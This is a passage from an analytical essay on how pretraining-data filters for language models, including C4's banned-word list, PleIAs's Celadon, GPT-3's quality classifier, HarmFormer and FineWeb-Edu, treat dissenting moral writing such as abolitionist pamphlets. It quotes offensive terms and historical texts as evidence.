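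Some of the gap may come from the dialect model. It was trained on tweets, where swearing is common, so it may label a page African American English partly because of words that are also on the list. One of these is a reclaimed slur, which Dodge and colleagues note is less offensive when a Black speaker uses it. This overlap probably doesn't explain a nearly sevenfold difference, but nobody has separated the two effects. A page's dialect is also weak evidence of whether it argues for anything.

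The audit's most relevant results for dissenting moral text concern sexual orientation. Of the identity terms that Dodge and colleagues checked, those for sexual orientation, including "heterosexual", were the most likely to appear in removed pages. They read a random sample of 50 removed documents mentioning "lesbian" and "gay", and found that 22% and 36% respectively were neither offensive nor sexual. With so few documents, the true figures could easily be ten points higher or lower. Several of the harmless pages were about same-sex relationships, including marriage, and the removed text included legislative discussions of same-sex marriage.

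Critics of filtering can fairly cite those debates. An argument for same-sex marriage was dissent in much of the United States in 2011, and by 2019 the argument against it was becoming dissent in some places. The list would filter both arguments in the same way. Dodge and colleagues estimate that 92% of C4's pages date from between 2011 and 2019. Defenders of the list can reply that 78% and 64% of the sampled pages were offensive or sexual, which is roughly what it was meant to catch. Neither side can calculate a removal rate from these numbers, because nobody counted the harmless pages that stayed in.

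Dodge and colleagues recommend against using such lists at all. They point out that how offensive a word is depends on who uses it and where, and that writing can be hateful without containing any listed word.

### Why long documents do worse

The removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens and the kept ones about 430, so the list removed 7.6% of the documents but 21% of the text. Hugging Face's more exact counts put the number of removed documents nearer 28.5 million, which raises their average length to nearly 1,500 tokens. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's in My Big Data?*, counted the finished collection with different software and got about 420 tokens per document.

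Part of this gap follows from the rule itself, because every extra word is another chance of a match. Suppose each word has probability *p* of being on the list, independently of the others. A text of *n* words then has probability (1 − *p*)^*n* of containing no listed word, so the rule drops it with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If one word in 20,000 is listed, the chances of being dropped are as follows.

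| Length in words | Chance of removal |
|---|---|
| 400 | 2% |
| 2,000 | 10% |
| 5,000 | 22% |
| 20,000 | 63% |

Listed words cluster in certain documents instead of occurring independently. A pornographic story may contain dozens of them, while a long treatise on soil may contain none. As a result, fewer documents contain a listed word than the formula predicts from the words' overall frequency. Some of the gap in C4 may also exist because erotic fiction and forum threads run long. The formula works best for words that appear by chance, such as a surname or an insult in a quotation.

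How someone posts a text can matter as much as what it says. At the same value of *p*, a 20,000-word tract on a single page has a 63% chance of being removed entirely. If a library posts it as ten chapters of 2,000 words, each chapter has a 10% chance of removal, and on average only one is lost. Whole books also face the limit of 190,000 characters per page, or a little over 30,000 words. *Uncle Tom's Cabin*, at about 180,000 words, would be several times over the limit if it were all on one page.

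A long defence of slavery runs the same risk as a long attack on it. Length matters more to dissenters only because attacking a settled view usually takes more explaining. Benjamin Lay's book ran to more than 250 pages, while the Quakers needed only a newspaper notice to disclaim it.

### Trying the list on a petition and a pamphlet

C4's engineers used a version of the Shutterstock list with over 400 entries. *swearWords.json*, a file on the code-sharing site GitHub, has 341 and looks like an earlier copy. It includes all eight words that Dodge and colleagues, Stranisci and Hardmeier, and Orr give as examples from the list. C4's version may still differ. Orr notes that the Washington Post found over 72,000 instances of "swastika" in C4, though a filter that blocked that word should have removed nearly all of them.

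On the 341-entry version, several words that matter to antislavery writing are listed, while close relatives of the same words are not.

| Removes the page | Passes |
|---|---|
| negro | negroes, slave, slavery |
| rape, raping, rapist | raped, rapes |
| bondage, tied up, domination | chains, whipped, oppression |
| ass, xx | asses, xxi |

The list includes "rape" but not "raped", so the filter rejects a sentence that mentions the rape of a woman but passes one saying that an overseer raped a woman. "Tied up" is presumably listed for its sexual sense, but it is also an ordinary phrase in accounts of whippings.

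The Germantown petition of 1688 passes the C4 word filter. It has fewer than a thousand words, and its spelling of the racial term, "negers", is not on the list. The petitioners defend armed revolt and accuse slave-owners of committing adultery "in others" by separating wives from husbands and giving them to other men, but neither passage contains a listed word. C4 might still exclude the petition because of its odd spelling, since its language detector had to be at least 99% sure that a page was English.

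The full text of David Walker's *Appeal* fails because it contains the phrase "a negro driver", which is enough to remove the whole pamphlet. The phrase describes a slave trader in a newspaper report from August 1829 that Walker reprints. The trader was marching some sixty enslaved people through Kentucky when the men, who had filed through their irons, attacked him. One of the women then helped him escape on his horse, and Walker includes the story to condemn her. The words in Walker's threats, such as "destruction", "tyrants" and "wretches", are all acceptable, and so is "kill" by itself, so a page with only his most violent paragraphs could stay in.

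Woolman's title, *Some Considerations on the Keeping of Negroes*, passes the filter because its racial term is plural. Lay's title contains "Bondage", so the filter would remove any page that gives it in full in an ordinary sentence, even one by a historian who thinks Lay was a crank. Lay's phrase "filthy leprosy" doesn't match anything on the list. The Ten Commandments in the King James Bible contain two matches, in "the house of bondage" and a neighbour's "ass". Citing the chapter in the old style, as Exodus xx., adds a third.

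For antislavery writing, the filtering premise partly holds. Period writing about slavery tends to use the words "negro" and "bondage", so the list will remove it more often than equally good writing about farming. The list also removes proslavery writing. George Fitzhugh, a Virginian who defended slavery in the 1850s, wrote a chapter called "Negro Slavery", and the list would remove a page with that phrase in a sentence, just as it removes Walker's. A hate-speech lexicon that Stranisci and Hardmeier also tested could remove more writing from both sides, since its most common match was "slave".

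The bias is stronger where a reformer has to name the condemned practice. The list includes "sodomy", the legal name of the crime that gay rights campaigners wanted to abolish. They could hardly argue for repeal without using the word, but someone who only wanted to call homosexuality immoral could easily avoid it.

The list also weakens the reply that a model can learn about a reform from later histories. Martin Luther King's 1963 speech at the Lincoln Memorial says that "the Negro still is not free", so the filter removes a history that quotes the line, however respectable its publisher. Citations can have the same effect. W. Sherman Savage published his research on abolitionist papers in the mail in the *Journal of Negro History*, the leading early journal of Black American history. A modern article on Charleston's postmaster that cites Savage in full could be removed because of the journal's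 name.

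## Toxicity classifiers on old newspapers and books

A toxicity classifier can avoid many of the word list's mistakes because it scores a whole passage and can learn that the same word matters more in some contexts than in others. How well this works depends mostly on its training examples.

To train a toxicity classifier, developers collect texts, usually online comments, and have people label each as toxic or harmless. They adjust the classifier until its output matches the labels as closely as possible. For a new text, a typical classifier combines the evidence into a sum *z* and converts it into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*z*)). A sum of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a sum of 2 gives 0.88, and a sum of 4.6 gives 0.99. The score measures how confidently the classifier assigns the label "toxic", not how bad the text is, so a trivial insult in familiar wording can score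 higher than a frightening threat in unusual wording.

A label doesn't show which features of a comment made it toxic. If commenters mostly write "kill" in threats and use capitals to shout, both features raise the classifier's score, which works well enough on similar comments. But in a newspaper from 1850, "kill" may come from a court report and the capitals from a headline. The classifier also doesn't detect when a text is unlike its training data, so it still gives a strange text a score, sometimes an extreme one.

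The best-known bias of these classifiers came from the people who labelled their training data. In 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues reported in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* that labellers marked tweets in African American English as offensive more often than other tweets. Classifiers trained on such labels were up to twice as likely to flag tweets by African Americans as tweets by other people. Labellers marked fewer tweets in African American English as offensive when Sap and colleagues told them which dialect a tweet was probably in.

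Large language models now do much of the labelling. They follow written definitions, some of which target prejudice and exclude vulgar words. This could reduce the dialect problem, since swearing and reclaimed slurs probably caused part of it, but a model trained on web text may have learned the same associations as the human labellers. Celadon and HarmFormer, two recent classifiers with labels of this kind, were released without error rates by dialect.

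### An existing classifier on Common Corpus

The French start-up PleIAs built Common Corpus, a collection of text that is out of copyright or openly licensed. The first release, in 2024, consisted mainly of books and periodicals, most of them from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Such a collection can include dissenting moral texts in their original wording, along with the writing they opposed. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Rosas Hinostroza and colleagues, 2025) lists 21 million digitised American newspapers, dated 1690 to 1963, among the collection's sources.

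Before filtering the collection, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Toxicity of the Commons*, tried an existing classifier on a sample of it. The classifier, which was trained on present-day web text, gave a toxicity score of 0.99 to a passage of biblical dietary law that forbids the Israelites to eat animals they find dead or to "seethe a kid in his mother's milk". Arnett and colleagues suspect that the archaic English raised the score. The word "kid" may also have raised it, since in modern comments it usually means a child.

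A newspaper report about a drunken man who cut his mother's throat also scored 0.99. An inscription on a French church bell scored 0.97. It records that a cathedral cantor gave the bell in 1753 to thank God for winning a lawsuit over ceremonial honours. The text is all in capitals, and the software that converted the scanned page to text (OCR) had turned some accented letters into stray symbols.

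Arnett and colleagues chose these texts as illustrations from among the highest-scoring ones. They didn't count how many harmless texts scored that high, so the examples don't give an error rate. The murder report may not be an error, because the man in it threatens to kill his mother and then attacks her with a razor, and a classifier for comment threads should detect threats.

Antislavery writing has many of the features that raised these scores. Abolitionists quoted scripture and described killings and whippings, and David Walker wrote whole words in capitals. But proslavery sermons are just as archaic, and their scans are just as faulty. The existing classifier would have been a bad filter for old text in general, and it would have removed a somewhat larger share of dissenting writing because dissenters had more reason to describe cruelty.

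### How Celadon works

PleIAs therefore trained its own classifier, Celadon, on old text. It scores each passage from 0 to 3 in five categories, four for prejudice (about race or origin, gender or sexuality, religion, and disability) and one for violence and abuse. A passage gets 0 if it mentions stereotypes or violence only objectively, 1 if it implies a prejudice, and 2 if it states one openly but without aggression. A score of 3 covers overt hatred, claims that one group is superior, calls for violence, and persuasive descriptions of stereotypes.

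The labels came from Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. Arnett and colleagues first scored about fifteen newspaper passages by hand, then used those scores to refine the written instructions and choose among three models. GPT-3.5 tended to score lower than the people had, while Claude 3 Haiku scored higher and was the most likely to refuse. Llama's scores were the closest, and it labelled 2 million passages in nine languages. Most were harmless, so the team left out many of those and trained Celadon, a much smaller model than Llama, on about 640,000 passages. Celadon scores 100,000 passages in five minutes, while Llama takes almost three and a half hours.

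On 133,000 further passages, Celadon gave the same score for race as Llama 95% of the time, but a classifier that always gave a score of 0 would have matched Llama 92% of the time, because Llama had scored 92% of those passages 0. Arnett and colleagues prefer a weighted accuracy, which is the average of Celadon's rates of agreement with Llama on passages that Llama had scored 0, 1, 2 and 3. For race, those rates were 98%, 62%, 70% and 64%, which average 73%. Weighted accuracy across the five dimensions ranged from 70% for disability to 74.5% for violence.

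These figures measure agreement with Llama, and Llama's scores can be compared with human ones only on the fifteen or so passages scored by hand. Some passages that Llama scored 3 are dissenting in a broad sense. One is an essay arguing that missionaries in Alaska ruled the Indians of the interior like despots and harmed them. It calls the Jesuit priests there a "collection of parasites", and Llama gave it 3 for religion. Another is an appeal to Southern farmers, warning that the North is taking their wealth as white settlers had once taken Native Americans' land. Llama gave it 3 for race, on the grounds that it portrayed Native Americans as less intelligent.

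A third passage demands that the state free any woman held in a convent against her will. It is openly anti-Catholic and tells readers never to trust a priest. Llama gave it a 3 for gender because it mentions marriage and motherhood. Like the Alaskan essay, it combines a moral complaint with a prejudice, and a single score can't separate the two.

### Keep, warn or rewrite

Arnett and colleagues add up the five scores, and the total, which can range from 0 to 15, determines what happens to the passage.

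| Total | Treatment |
|---|---|
| 0 to 3, with no single score of 3 | Keep unchanged |
| 3 from a single score, or 4 to 6 | Keep, with a content warning in front |
| 7 or more | Have Llama rewrite the passage |

They deliberately set these thresholds leniently because old public-domain text is scarce, they wanted to preserve its historical character, and they considered over-correction almost as damaging as under-correction. Two scores can total at most 6, so a passage must score on at least three dimensions to be rewritten. A call to lynch Black people that scored 3 for race, 3 for violence and 0 for everything else would therefore stay unchanged, with a warning added.

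An invented abolitionist passage shows how much depends on the reader:

> The slaveholders of the South are thieves to a man, and their churches bless the theft. Those they hold in chains may take up arms against them, and God will not call it murder.

A lenient reader could point out that slaveholders are neither a race nor a nationality, and that the passage blames churches for their conduct, not their faith. The passage openly defends violence but doesn't urge anyone to begin it, so this reader scores it 2 for violence and 0 for the rest. A strict reader sees a blanket condemnation of Southerners, an attack on their religion, and a call to arms. The last column shows the scores the strict reader would have given if the author had left out the clause about churches.

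| | Lenient reader | Strict reader | Strict reader, no churches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race or origin | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Gender or sexuality | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Religion | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Disability | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Violence and abuse | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **2** | **8** | **6** |
| **Outcome** | Keep | Rewrite | Content warning |

The strict reading is plausible. Llama gave a score of 3 for race to a newspaper's complaint that the government favoured Northerners for public office, partly because it classified the complaint as an insult to Southerners.

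If the passage is scored strictly, its remarks about the churches determine whether it keeps its wording. That matters for abolitionists, who often attacked several targets. Benjamin Lay called slave-owning Quakers apostates, and Walker criticised American preachers. A calm treatise arguing that Black people are better off as slaves could score 3 for race and 0 for everything else. It would then keep its full wording, with a warning added. A proslavery author who also wrote about the proper place of women, or the errors of other churches, would score higher.

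Arnett and colleagues print a real case of such disagreement. A newspaper correspondent in the South reports that white people there refuse manual labour because they consider it fit only for Black people, and concludes that Black workers can't support an equal number of "lazy whites who affect a superiority over them" (OCR errors corrected). The human annotators gave the passage 2 for race, although they noted that it criticised the system it described. Given only the instructions, Llama gave it 2, GPT-3.5 gave it 1 and Claude gave it 3. When the instructions included three scored examples, all three models gave it 3. If the passage has no points on other dimensions, a score of 1 or 2 leaves it unchanged, and a score of 3 puts a warning in front of it.

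### What happens to the argument

A content warning leaves the passage intact. Llama writes a short explanation, in the passage's language, of why the passage may be harmful, and the explanation goes before the passage during training. Llama can also respond that nothing in the passage is harmful. The invented abolitionist's whole argument would stay in the training data, though a model might learn to associate such arguments with warnings.

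Rewriting is riskier. Llama is instructed to mask whatever is problematic while staying as close as possible to the original style, tone, content and wording. One of the sample rewrites uses the report on Southern labour, although its scores were not high enough to require rewriting. "Whites" become "wealthy landowners", "blacks" become "laborers", and the "lazy whites" become "idle individuals". These changes turn a complaint that one race was living off the work of another into a complaint about idle landlords. The new complaint doesn't make sense, because the wealthy landowners still refuse to work "no matter if poverty stares them in the face".

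The other sample is a hostile newspaper item about John Mercer Langston, a Black politician contesting a seat in Congress. Langston claimed that supporters of William Mahone, a rival Republican, "stole votes" cast for him. In the rewrite they "mishandled" the votes, a change explained in the list of edits as made "to reduce the tone of accusation". The original also used a slur to say that the administration had a talent for disposing of Black politicians in ways that pleased white Republicans. In the rewrite, the administration has a talent for "addressing the concerns of African American leaders". This removes the slur but also turns a charge of racial cynicism into something close to praise.

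Moral writing often makes its argument through its accusations. The Germantown petitioners of 1688 reasoned that buying stolen people was no better than stealing them, an argument that fails if "stolen" becomes "acquired". A rewriter that softened "stole" for Langston could do the same to "thieves" in the invented passage. It might produce "Those who held slaves caused great harm, and the people they held had reason to object." The condemnation of slavery remains, but the claims that slaveholding is theft and that slaves may fight are gone.

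The argument for rewriting is that the usual alternative, deletion, preserves nothing. A model can still learn from a softened abolitionist text that somebody objected to slavery, and roughly why. But rewriting, unlike deletion, creates a false record, in which people of the 1830s argue in the language of modern press releases. It can also falsify the views that abolitionists opposed. Arnett and colleagues report that when a passage consists only of a toxic belief, Llama rewrites it to argue against that belief. A model trained on enough of these rewrites would find it harder to learn what abolitionists were arguing against.

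PleIAs reports in *Detoxifying the Commons*, its announcement of Celadon, that only about 1% of the data was rewritten. Dissenting texts are rare enough that this 1% could still include most of them.

Language models may also have altered some passages before Celadon scored them. PleIAs uses another model, OCRonos, to repair OCR errors, and Langlais and colleagues acknowledge that it can rewrite badly damaged pages more than it corrects them. One passage that Arnett and colleagues attribute to the old American newspapers describes a terrorist who was "radicalized online". Another is a lurid anti-Jesuit oath that breaks off into a chatbot's refusal to continue. A language model must have written at least part of each, possibly during the repair. The same process could alter a dissenting pamphlet on cheap paper, whatever its toxicity score.

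### What PleIAs did with the collection

PleIAs has given differing accounts of how it used Celadon. Arnett and colleagues describe adding warnings and rewriting text, and *Detoxifying the Commons* presents both as better than deletion. In *Announcing Common Corpus*, Stasenko and Langlais describe a process "to remove or synthetically rewrite" harmful text. On the dataset's page in late 2024, PleIAs reported removing texts with high Celadon scores and texts containing offensive terms and slurs.

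If the company did delete every text with a slur, it added the kind of word list that Arnett and colleagues criticise for ignoring context. They found that "bitch" always meant a female animal in one set of historical newspapers, and their annotators deliberately ignored slurs when scoring. Deleting every text with a slur would also remove a former slave's account that quotes the slur an overseer used against him.

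The collection has since changed, and the version that Langlais and colleagues describe in 2025 has about 2 trillion tokens and includes computer code, scientific papers and government documents. The old books and newspapers make up 886 billion tokens, or 44%. Celadon is still the toxicity filter, but Langlais and colleagues warn that it may not work on web text, which they didn't design it for. They also report that Anthropic and several other developers already use the collection, so PleIAs's choices about old text may affect other developers' models as well as its own.

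### Pages about a harm and pages that promote it

The more recent *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) partly answers the worry about dissent. Mendu and colleagues argue that dividing pages into safe and toxic confuses harmful writing with writing about harm, so they use three classes. "Safe" pages have nothing to do with a harm, "topical" pages report, analyse or criticise one, and "toxic" pages promote one. A history of American riots is topical, as is an article on why some people believe the earth is flat. They apply these classes to five kinds of harm: hate and violence, ideological harm, sexual content, illegal activities and self-harm. They want developers to remove toxic pages and keep topical ones.

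GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, sorted 3 million web pages on this basis, a million each from Common Crawl, C4, and FineWeb. FineWeb is a large open collection that its developers had also filtered.

| | Toxic pages | Topical pages |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 4.1% | 3.4% |
| C4 | 2.1% | 6.8% |
| FineWeb | 3.9% | 10.6% |

Topical pages are twice as common in C4 as in the raw crawl, and three times as common in FineWeb. If the crawl sample resembles what each team started with, C4's filters kept topical pages at about twice the overall rate, and FineWeb's at about three times. This counts against the idea that filters remove most discussion of disturbing subjects. But the average crawled page is poor, so topical pages can easily be kept more often than average. Mendu and colleagues note that Common Crawl has more shopping pages, which quality filters discard. Testing the filtering premise requires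 comparing dissent with other writing of similar worth, and the table has no figures for that.

Mendu and colleagues then trained a smaller classifier, HarmFormer, on GPT-4o's labels. It does well overall, with an F1 score of 0.85 for toxic pages. F1 combines precision, the fraction of flagged pages that are toxic, with recall, the fraction of toxic pages that the classifier flags. For hate and violence, the category closest to antislavery writing, precision was 0.59 and recall was 0.44, for an F1 of 0.51. About four in ten of the pages HarmFormer flagged in this category were false alarms. Overall, most of its false alarms were pages that only report a hateful statement or violent act. The former prisoner's blog post about solitary confinement, which quotes the guards' insults, resembles those pages.

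A better classifier could presumably reduce those errors, but the three classes would still protect some dissenters more than others. A modern history of Walker's *Appeal* is clearly topical, and so is Woolman's essay, because the topical class includes constructive criticism of violent ideologies. The *Appeal* itself is harder to classify because it defends killing in self-defence, and Walker and the Southern legislatures disagreed about whether that promotes violence or criticises it.

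The list of harms raises the same difficulty. Under ideological harm, the toxic class includes "political radicalization content". Amos Kendall, the postmaster general who let his staff hold back abolitionist papers in 1835, would have put those papers in that class. Under illegal activities, policy discussion counts as topical and guides to committing crimes count as toxic. Directions for hiding a runaway would therefore have been toxic under the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, while an article calling for the act's repeal would have been topical.

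## GPT-3's quality filter and student journalism

A quality classifier compares a page with good examples rather than harmful ones, so it can reject a harmless page just for being unlike the good examples. The best-studied early case is the filter OpenAI built for GPT-3, the language model it released in 2020.

### How the filter chose pages

OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), describes the filter in a short appendix. OpenAI trained a logistic regression to distinguish a set of reference texts from unfiltered Common Crawl pages. The reference texts were Wikipedia, books and WebText, OpenAI's collection of pages linked from the discussion site Reddit. The classifier adds up one weight for each word on a page and, like a typical toxicity classifier, turns the sum into a score between 0 and 1. Nobody rated any page for quality. A word raises the score if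 it is more common in the reference texts than in the crawl, whatever the reason.

OpenAI then used the score to set the odds of keeping each page, instead of applying a fixed threshold. For each page, software drew a random number from a Pareto distribution, which produces mostly small values, and kept the page if the number was larger than 1 minus the score. A draw exceeds *x* with probability (1 + *x*)^−9, so a page with score *s* is kept with probability (2 − *s*)^−9.

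| Score | Chance of survival |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 100% |
| 0.95 | 64% |
| 0.90 | 42% |
| 0.85 | 28% |
| 0.50 | 2.6% |
| 0.00 | 0.2% |

OpenAI added the randomness to keep a few pages unlike its examples. If 1,000 dissenting texts all scored 0.5, the filter would keep about 26, whereas a fixed threshold of 0.6 would remove them all. But small differences in score can matter a good deal near the top of the scale, where a drop from 0.95 to 0.90 cuts a page's chance of being kept by about a third.

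Other developers adapted OpenAI's method. *The Pile* (2021), an open training collection, used pages linked from Reddit as its filter's only examples of good text, and *DataComp-LM* (2024) tested a mix of examples like OpenAI's as one of several options.

### The Reddit upvote rule

OpenAI had assembled WebText in 2019 for GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, from pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three points, or "karma". OpenAI's *gpt 2*, a page of code and notes, describes the score as a sign that other users found a link interesting, "whether educational or funny".

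The rule required a net score of at least three, not just three upvotes as people usually describe it, because a post's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes, according to *What Is Reddit?*, an introduction to the site. A link with fifty upvotes and forty-eight downvotes would therefore fail, even though one with only three upvotes and no downvotes would qualify. This disadvantages writing that divides its readers. However, Reddit consists of many separate communities, called subreddits, and a score of three in any one of them was enough, so a dissenter didn't need the approval of most Reddit users.

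Some extreme writing got in this way. OpenAI didn't publish WebText, so researchers mostly study OpenWebText, an open imitation of about 8 million documents collected by the same rule. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a study of toxic output from language models, traced at least 3% of these documents to links shared in subreddits that Reddit had banned or restricted. It also found at least 4,000 documents in WebText itself that had been shared in a banned subreddit called WhiteRights. A toxicity classifier rated 4.3% of WebText's documents toxic, although OpenAI had excluded subreddits it considered offensive. A filter trained to treat this collection as good would not obviously penalise harshness in itself.

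Most of the collection is much tamer. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, found that 1% of the 311,000 sites in OpenWebText supplied 75% of its documents. The BBC, the Guardian, the Washington Post and the New York Times supplied the most, and blogging platforms such as Tumblr and Medium were also common sources. Reddit's users, who chose the material, were 71% male in 2016, and 43% called themselves liberal and 19% conservative.

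Reddit users' votes affected GPT-3 in two ways. WebText served as a standard for judging other pages, and an expanded version of it made up 22% of the training mix. Training went through that version about 2.9 times but covered less than half of the filtered crawl.

### Scoring 910,000 school articles

Because OpenAI had kept the filter private, Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt it from the published description. Their good examples were equal parts Wikipedia, OpenWebText and Books3, a large collection of copied e-books. On text held back from training, the replica correctly sorted 91.7% of documents into good examples and the rest. This accuracy shows that the two groups read differently, but not that one is better written.

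"Whose Language Counts as High Quality?" uses articles from American high school newspapers to see whose writing the filter would keep, because they are amateur prose of known origin. The articles date from 2010 to 2019 and come from school papers that used the same website template. There are 910,000 of them, from 1,410 schools, with every state represented. Each school's ZIP code and county link it to census data on the surrounding area.

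The students' articles scored lower than those by professional journalists. An interview in which a graduating senior advised younger students to drink coffee and "turn in your dang work" scored 0.001.

Gururangan and colleagues then compared the average scores of 968 schools, using a regression that estimates the effect of each factor with the others held fixed. Scores rose with urban location, parental education and home values, but no single effect was large. Counting a hundredth of the scale as one point, each of the following went with a rise of about one point:

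- an urban share of the county's population 14 percentage points higher
- a share of adults with degrees 17 percentage points higher
- home values twice as high
- a school four times as large

A school in an entirely rural county would average about seven points lower than one in an entirely urban county. All the factors in the model together explained 14% of the variance in schools' averages, so most of the differences between schools had other causes.

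In a second model, the shares of Black and Hispanic students had no significant effect on the quality scores. But school newspapers are presumably written mostly in standard English, so this test could easily miss lower scores for dialect. The result therefore doesn't show that the filter treats African American English better than the C4 word list does.

A third model added the Republican share of the county's 2016 vote. A share ten percentage points higher was associated with a score about one point lower, and rural location and home values were no longer significant. Gururangan and colleagues preferred the model without the vote because rural and Republican areas overlap so much, and because they thought wealth and geography were more likely to explain how students write. A conservative critic could reply that the data don't rule out a political slant, especially since Reddit's users lean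 left. The votes of a county's adults can't settle the question, because nobody recorded what opinions the students expressed.

### Politics, pronouns and false news

The results for opinion pieces bear more directly on dissent. Gururangan and colleagues used software to divide the vocabulary of 10,000 opinion pieces into ten topics, then estimated how topic, pronouns and length affected the score. The topic figures below are relative to a piece about food, and the words in brackets are the most typical of each topic.

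| Feature of the opinion piece | Effect on score, in points |
|---|---|
| Politics (Trump, president, election) | +35 |
| Sport (game, team, players) | +25 |
| Society (people, women, media) | +20 |
| Music (music, album, song) | +11 |
| School (school, college, year) | −4 |
| Holidays (christmas, dress, holiday) | −6 |
| Uses "I", "we" or "you" | −5 |
| Each doubling of length | +9 |

The filter gave its highest scores to teenagers' opinions about Donald Trump, so it is unlikely to be removing controversy. It doesn't seem to reward civic seriousness either, since sport came second. Both subjects probably scored well only because newspapers and Wikipedia cover them heavily.

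One of the school articles that scored 0.99 is about Colin Kaepernick, the American football player who knelt during the national anthem to protest against police violence. It is a third-person news report that mentions both positive and negative reactions to an advertisement he appeared in. A first-person argument for kneeling, written by Kaepernick himself, might have scored differently.

The five-point penalty for personal pronouns is smaller than the effect of topic, but it would reduce the chance of survival from 64% to 42% for a text that would otherwise score 0.95, if OpenAI's filter scored text as the replica does. By the same estimates, a writer could offset the penalty by making the text about 50% longer. Longer pages were more likely to be removed under the C4 word list, but here longer texts score higher. A long tract against an accepted practice would therefore benefit from its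 length, at least if the pattern in school newspapers holds for tracts.

Gururangan and colleagues also tested whether the filter's scores matched other standards of quality. They scored 9,900 articles from news outlets that a media-rating site considered factually reliable and 7,700 from outlets it considered unreliable, and found no significant difference between the two groups' scores. Their test result implies that the share of articles above any given score differed by only about two percentage points. An article claiming that the German government had begun starving unvaccinated people scored 0.93, and another accusing a global elite of wanting "to cull the masses" scored 0.98.

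The filter let through vaccine misinformation that read like news. A filter that favored text expressing mainstream opinions should have excluded some of it, though vaccine misinformation differs from dissenting moral writing.

Writing skill made little difference either. In 12,100 essays from an English test for non-native speakers, the examiners' marks correlated only weakly with the filter's scores (0.12, where 1 would be perfect agreement). The essay question mattered far more. Essays on whether advertisements make products seem better than they are averaged 0.74, while essays on whether young people do enough for their communities averaged 0.16. Both questions invite moral criticism, so the gap must come mostly from vocabulary. Essays on the merits of guided tours averaged 0.05, perhaps because people answer that question with personal stories.

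Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored below prizewinning nonfiction and novels, and even below amateur fiction. Some of the prizewinners came from Books3, the same collection that supplied good examples for the replica filter, so neither a prize nor a familiar source was enough to earn a high score for writing in an unusual form.

### Which dissenters the filter hurts

The replica gave low scores to informal, personal and amateur writing, but showed no sign of penalising political subjects or unorthodox claims. This gives limited support to the premise that quality filters remove dissenting writing, because the filter is biased against dissent only to the extent that dissenters write in those styles more than other good writers do.

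Many dissenters write in ways that GPT-3's quality filter would probably score low. Pamphleteers address their readers as "you", and diarists and witnesses say "I" because their authority comes from having been there. The invented former prisoner's post about solitary confinement is short, personal and set in one cell. David Walker threatened white Americans in the second person, and the Germantown petitioners wrote to their fellow Quakers as "we" in fewer than a thousand words. Thomas Clarkson wrote a long scholarly essay and would probably have scored well, as would a trained essayist who defended slavery, such as George Fitzhugh. A filter like this one would change which abolitionists a model is trained on more than it would change the balance between abolitionists and their opponents.

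The filter may also favor testimony published as a book. Books3 contains many novels, some of them presumably told in the first person, so a former slave's memoir could resemble the good examples more than the same memories on a personal web page would. How much that matters depends on how strictly developers filter. In *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, Gao (2021) tested a similar filter whose only good examples were pages linked from Reddit. As the filter became stricter, the share of book-like text in what it kept stayed steady until it was discarding around 60% of documents, then fell sharply. By Gao's figure, OpenAI discarded about 98.7%, though its good examples included books.

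The penalty on amateurs also needs qualifying, because the school articles scored lower than professional news, which most of the web is not. A private person making an argument does well compared with businesses such as shops and letting agencies. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) ran a version of the same replica on pages from 10.3 million websites whose owners describe themselves. When they kept only the top-scoring tenth of pages, 15% of pages from individuals' sites survived, compared with 8% from organisations' sites. The rate was 34% for self-described essayists and 32% for both reporters and atheists. When they instead removed the bottom tenth, home inspectors lost 33% of their pages and estate agents lost 23%.

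The figure for atheists is the closest either study comes to measuring heterodoxy, and it supports the defenders of filtering. But it is weak evidence, because it reflects who owned a site, not what the page argued, and atheism is a common position on Reddit. A direct test would compare the scores of opinion pieces matched for subject, length and pronouns, some defending the majority's moral view and some attacking it. This would take little work, because Gururangan and colleagues have published their replica of the filter.

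A quality filter could still remove much of the writing about causes that newspapers have not yet taken up. A student who argued that eating meat is wrong would use many of the same words as a restaurant review, and food scored 35 points below elections. If an article about an election scored 0.85 and the one about meat scored 0.50, the filter would have a 28% chance of keeping the first and a 2.6% chance of keeping the second. A complaint about the school dress code would probably do no better, because "school" and "dress" are typical of topics that scored even lower than food. Once a cause reaches Congress and the front pages, people discuss it in the vocabulary of political news, and the same argument could score much higher.

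## Filters that score educational value

GPT-3's filter only compared vocabularies, so OpenAI never had to write down what made a page good. Many newer filters start from a written definition. A large language model grades a sample of pages, and developers train a much smaller model to predict those grades, as with the toxicity classifier Celadon. The best-known dataset made this way is FineWeb-Edu, a subset of the open collection FineWeb. Its developers defined a good page as one that would be useful in a school.

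### The grading instructions

*The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes how Llama 3 graded 460,000 random pages from 0 to 5. The model had instructions to judge whether a page has "a high educational value" and would help teach children in primary or grade school, and to award points one at a time.

| Point | What the page must do |
|---|---|
| First | Give "some basic information relevant to educational topics", even among advertisements |
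| Second | Touch on educational matters, though perhaps superficially or in a disorganised way |
| Third | Introduce "key concepts relevant to school curricula", coherently |
| Fourth | Resemble a textbook chapter or tutorial, clearly written and no harder than grade school |
| Fifth | Be "outstanding in its educational value", without "non-educational or complex content" |

The developers set the level this low so that Llama wouldn't favour highly technical pages, such as abstracts of research papers. The instructions don't cover opinion, tone, offensive language or factual accuracy, so a page that attacks an accepted practice loses no points for the conclusion itself. It is most likely to miss the third point, because school curricula mostly cover what a society has already settled. An essay on why slavery was wrong fits the curriculum today but would not have fitted most American curricula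 in 1830.

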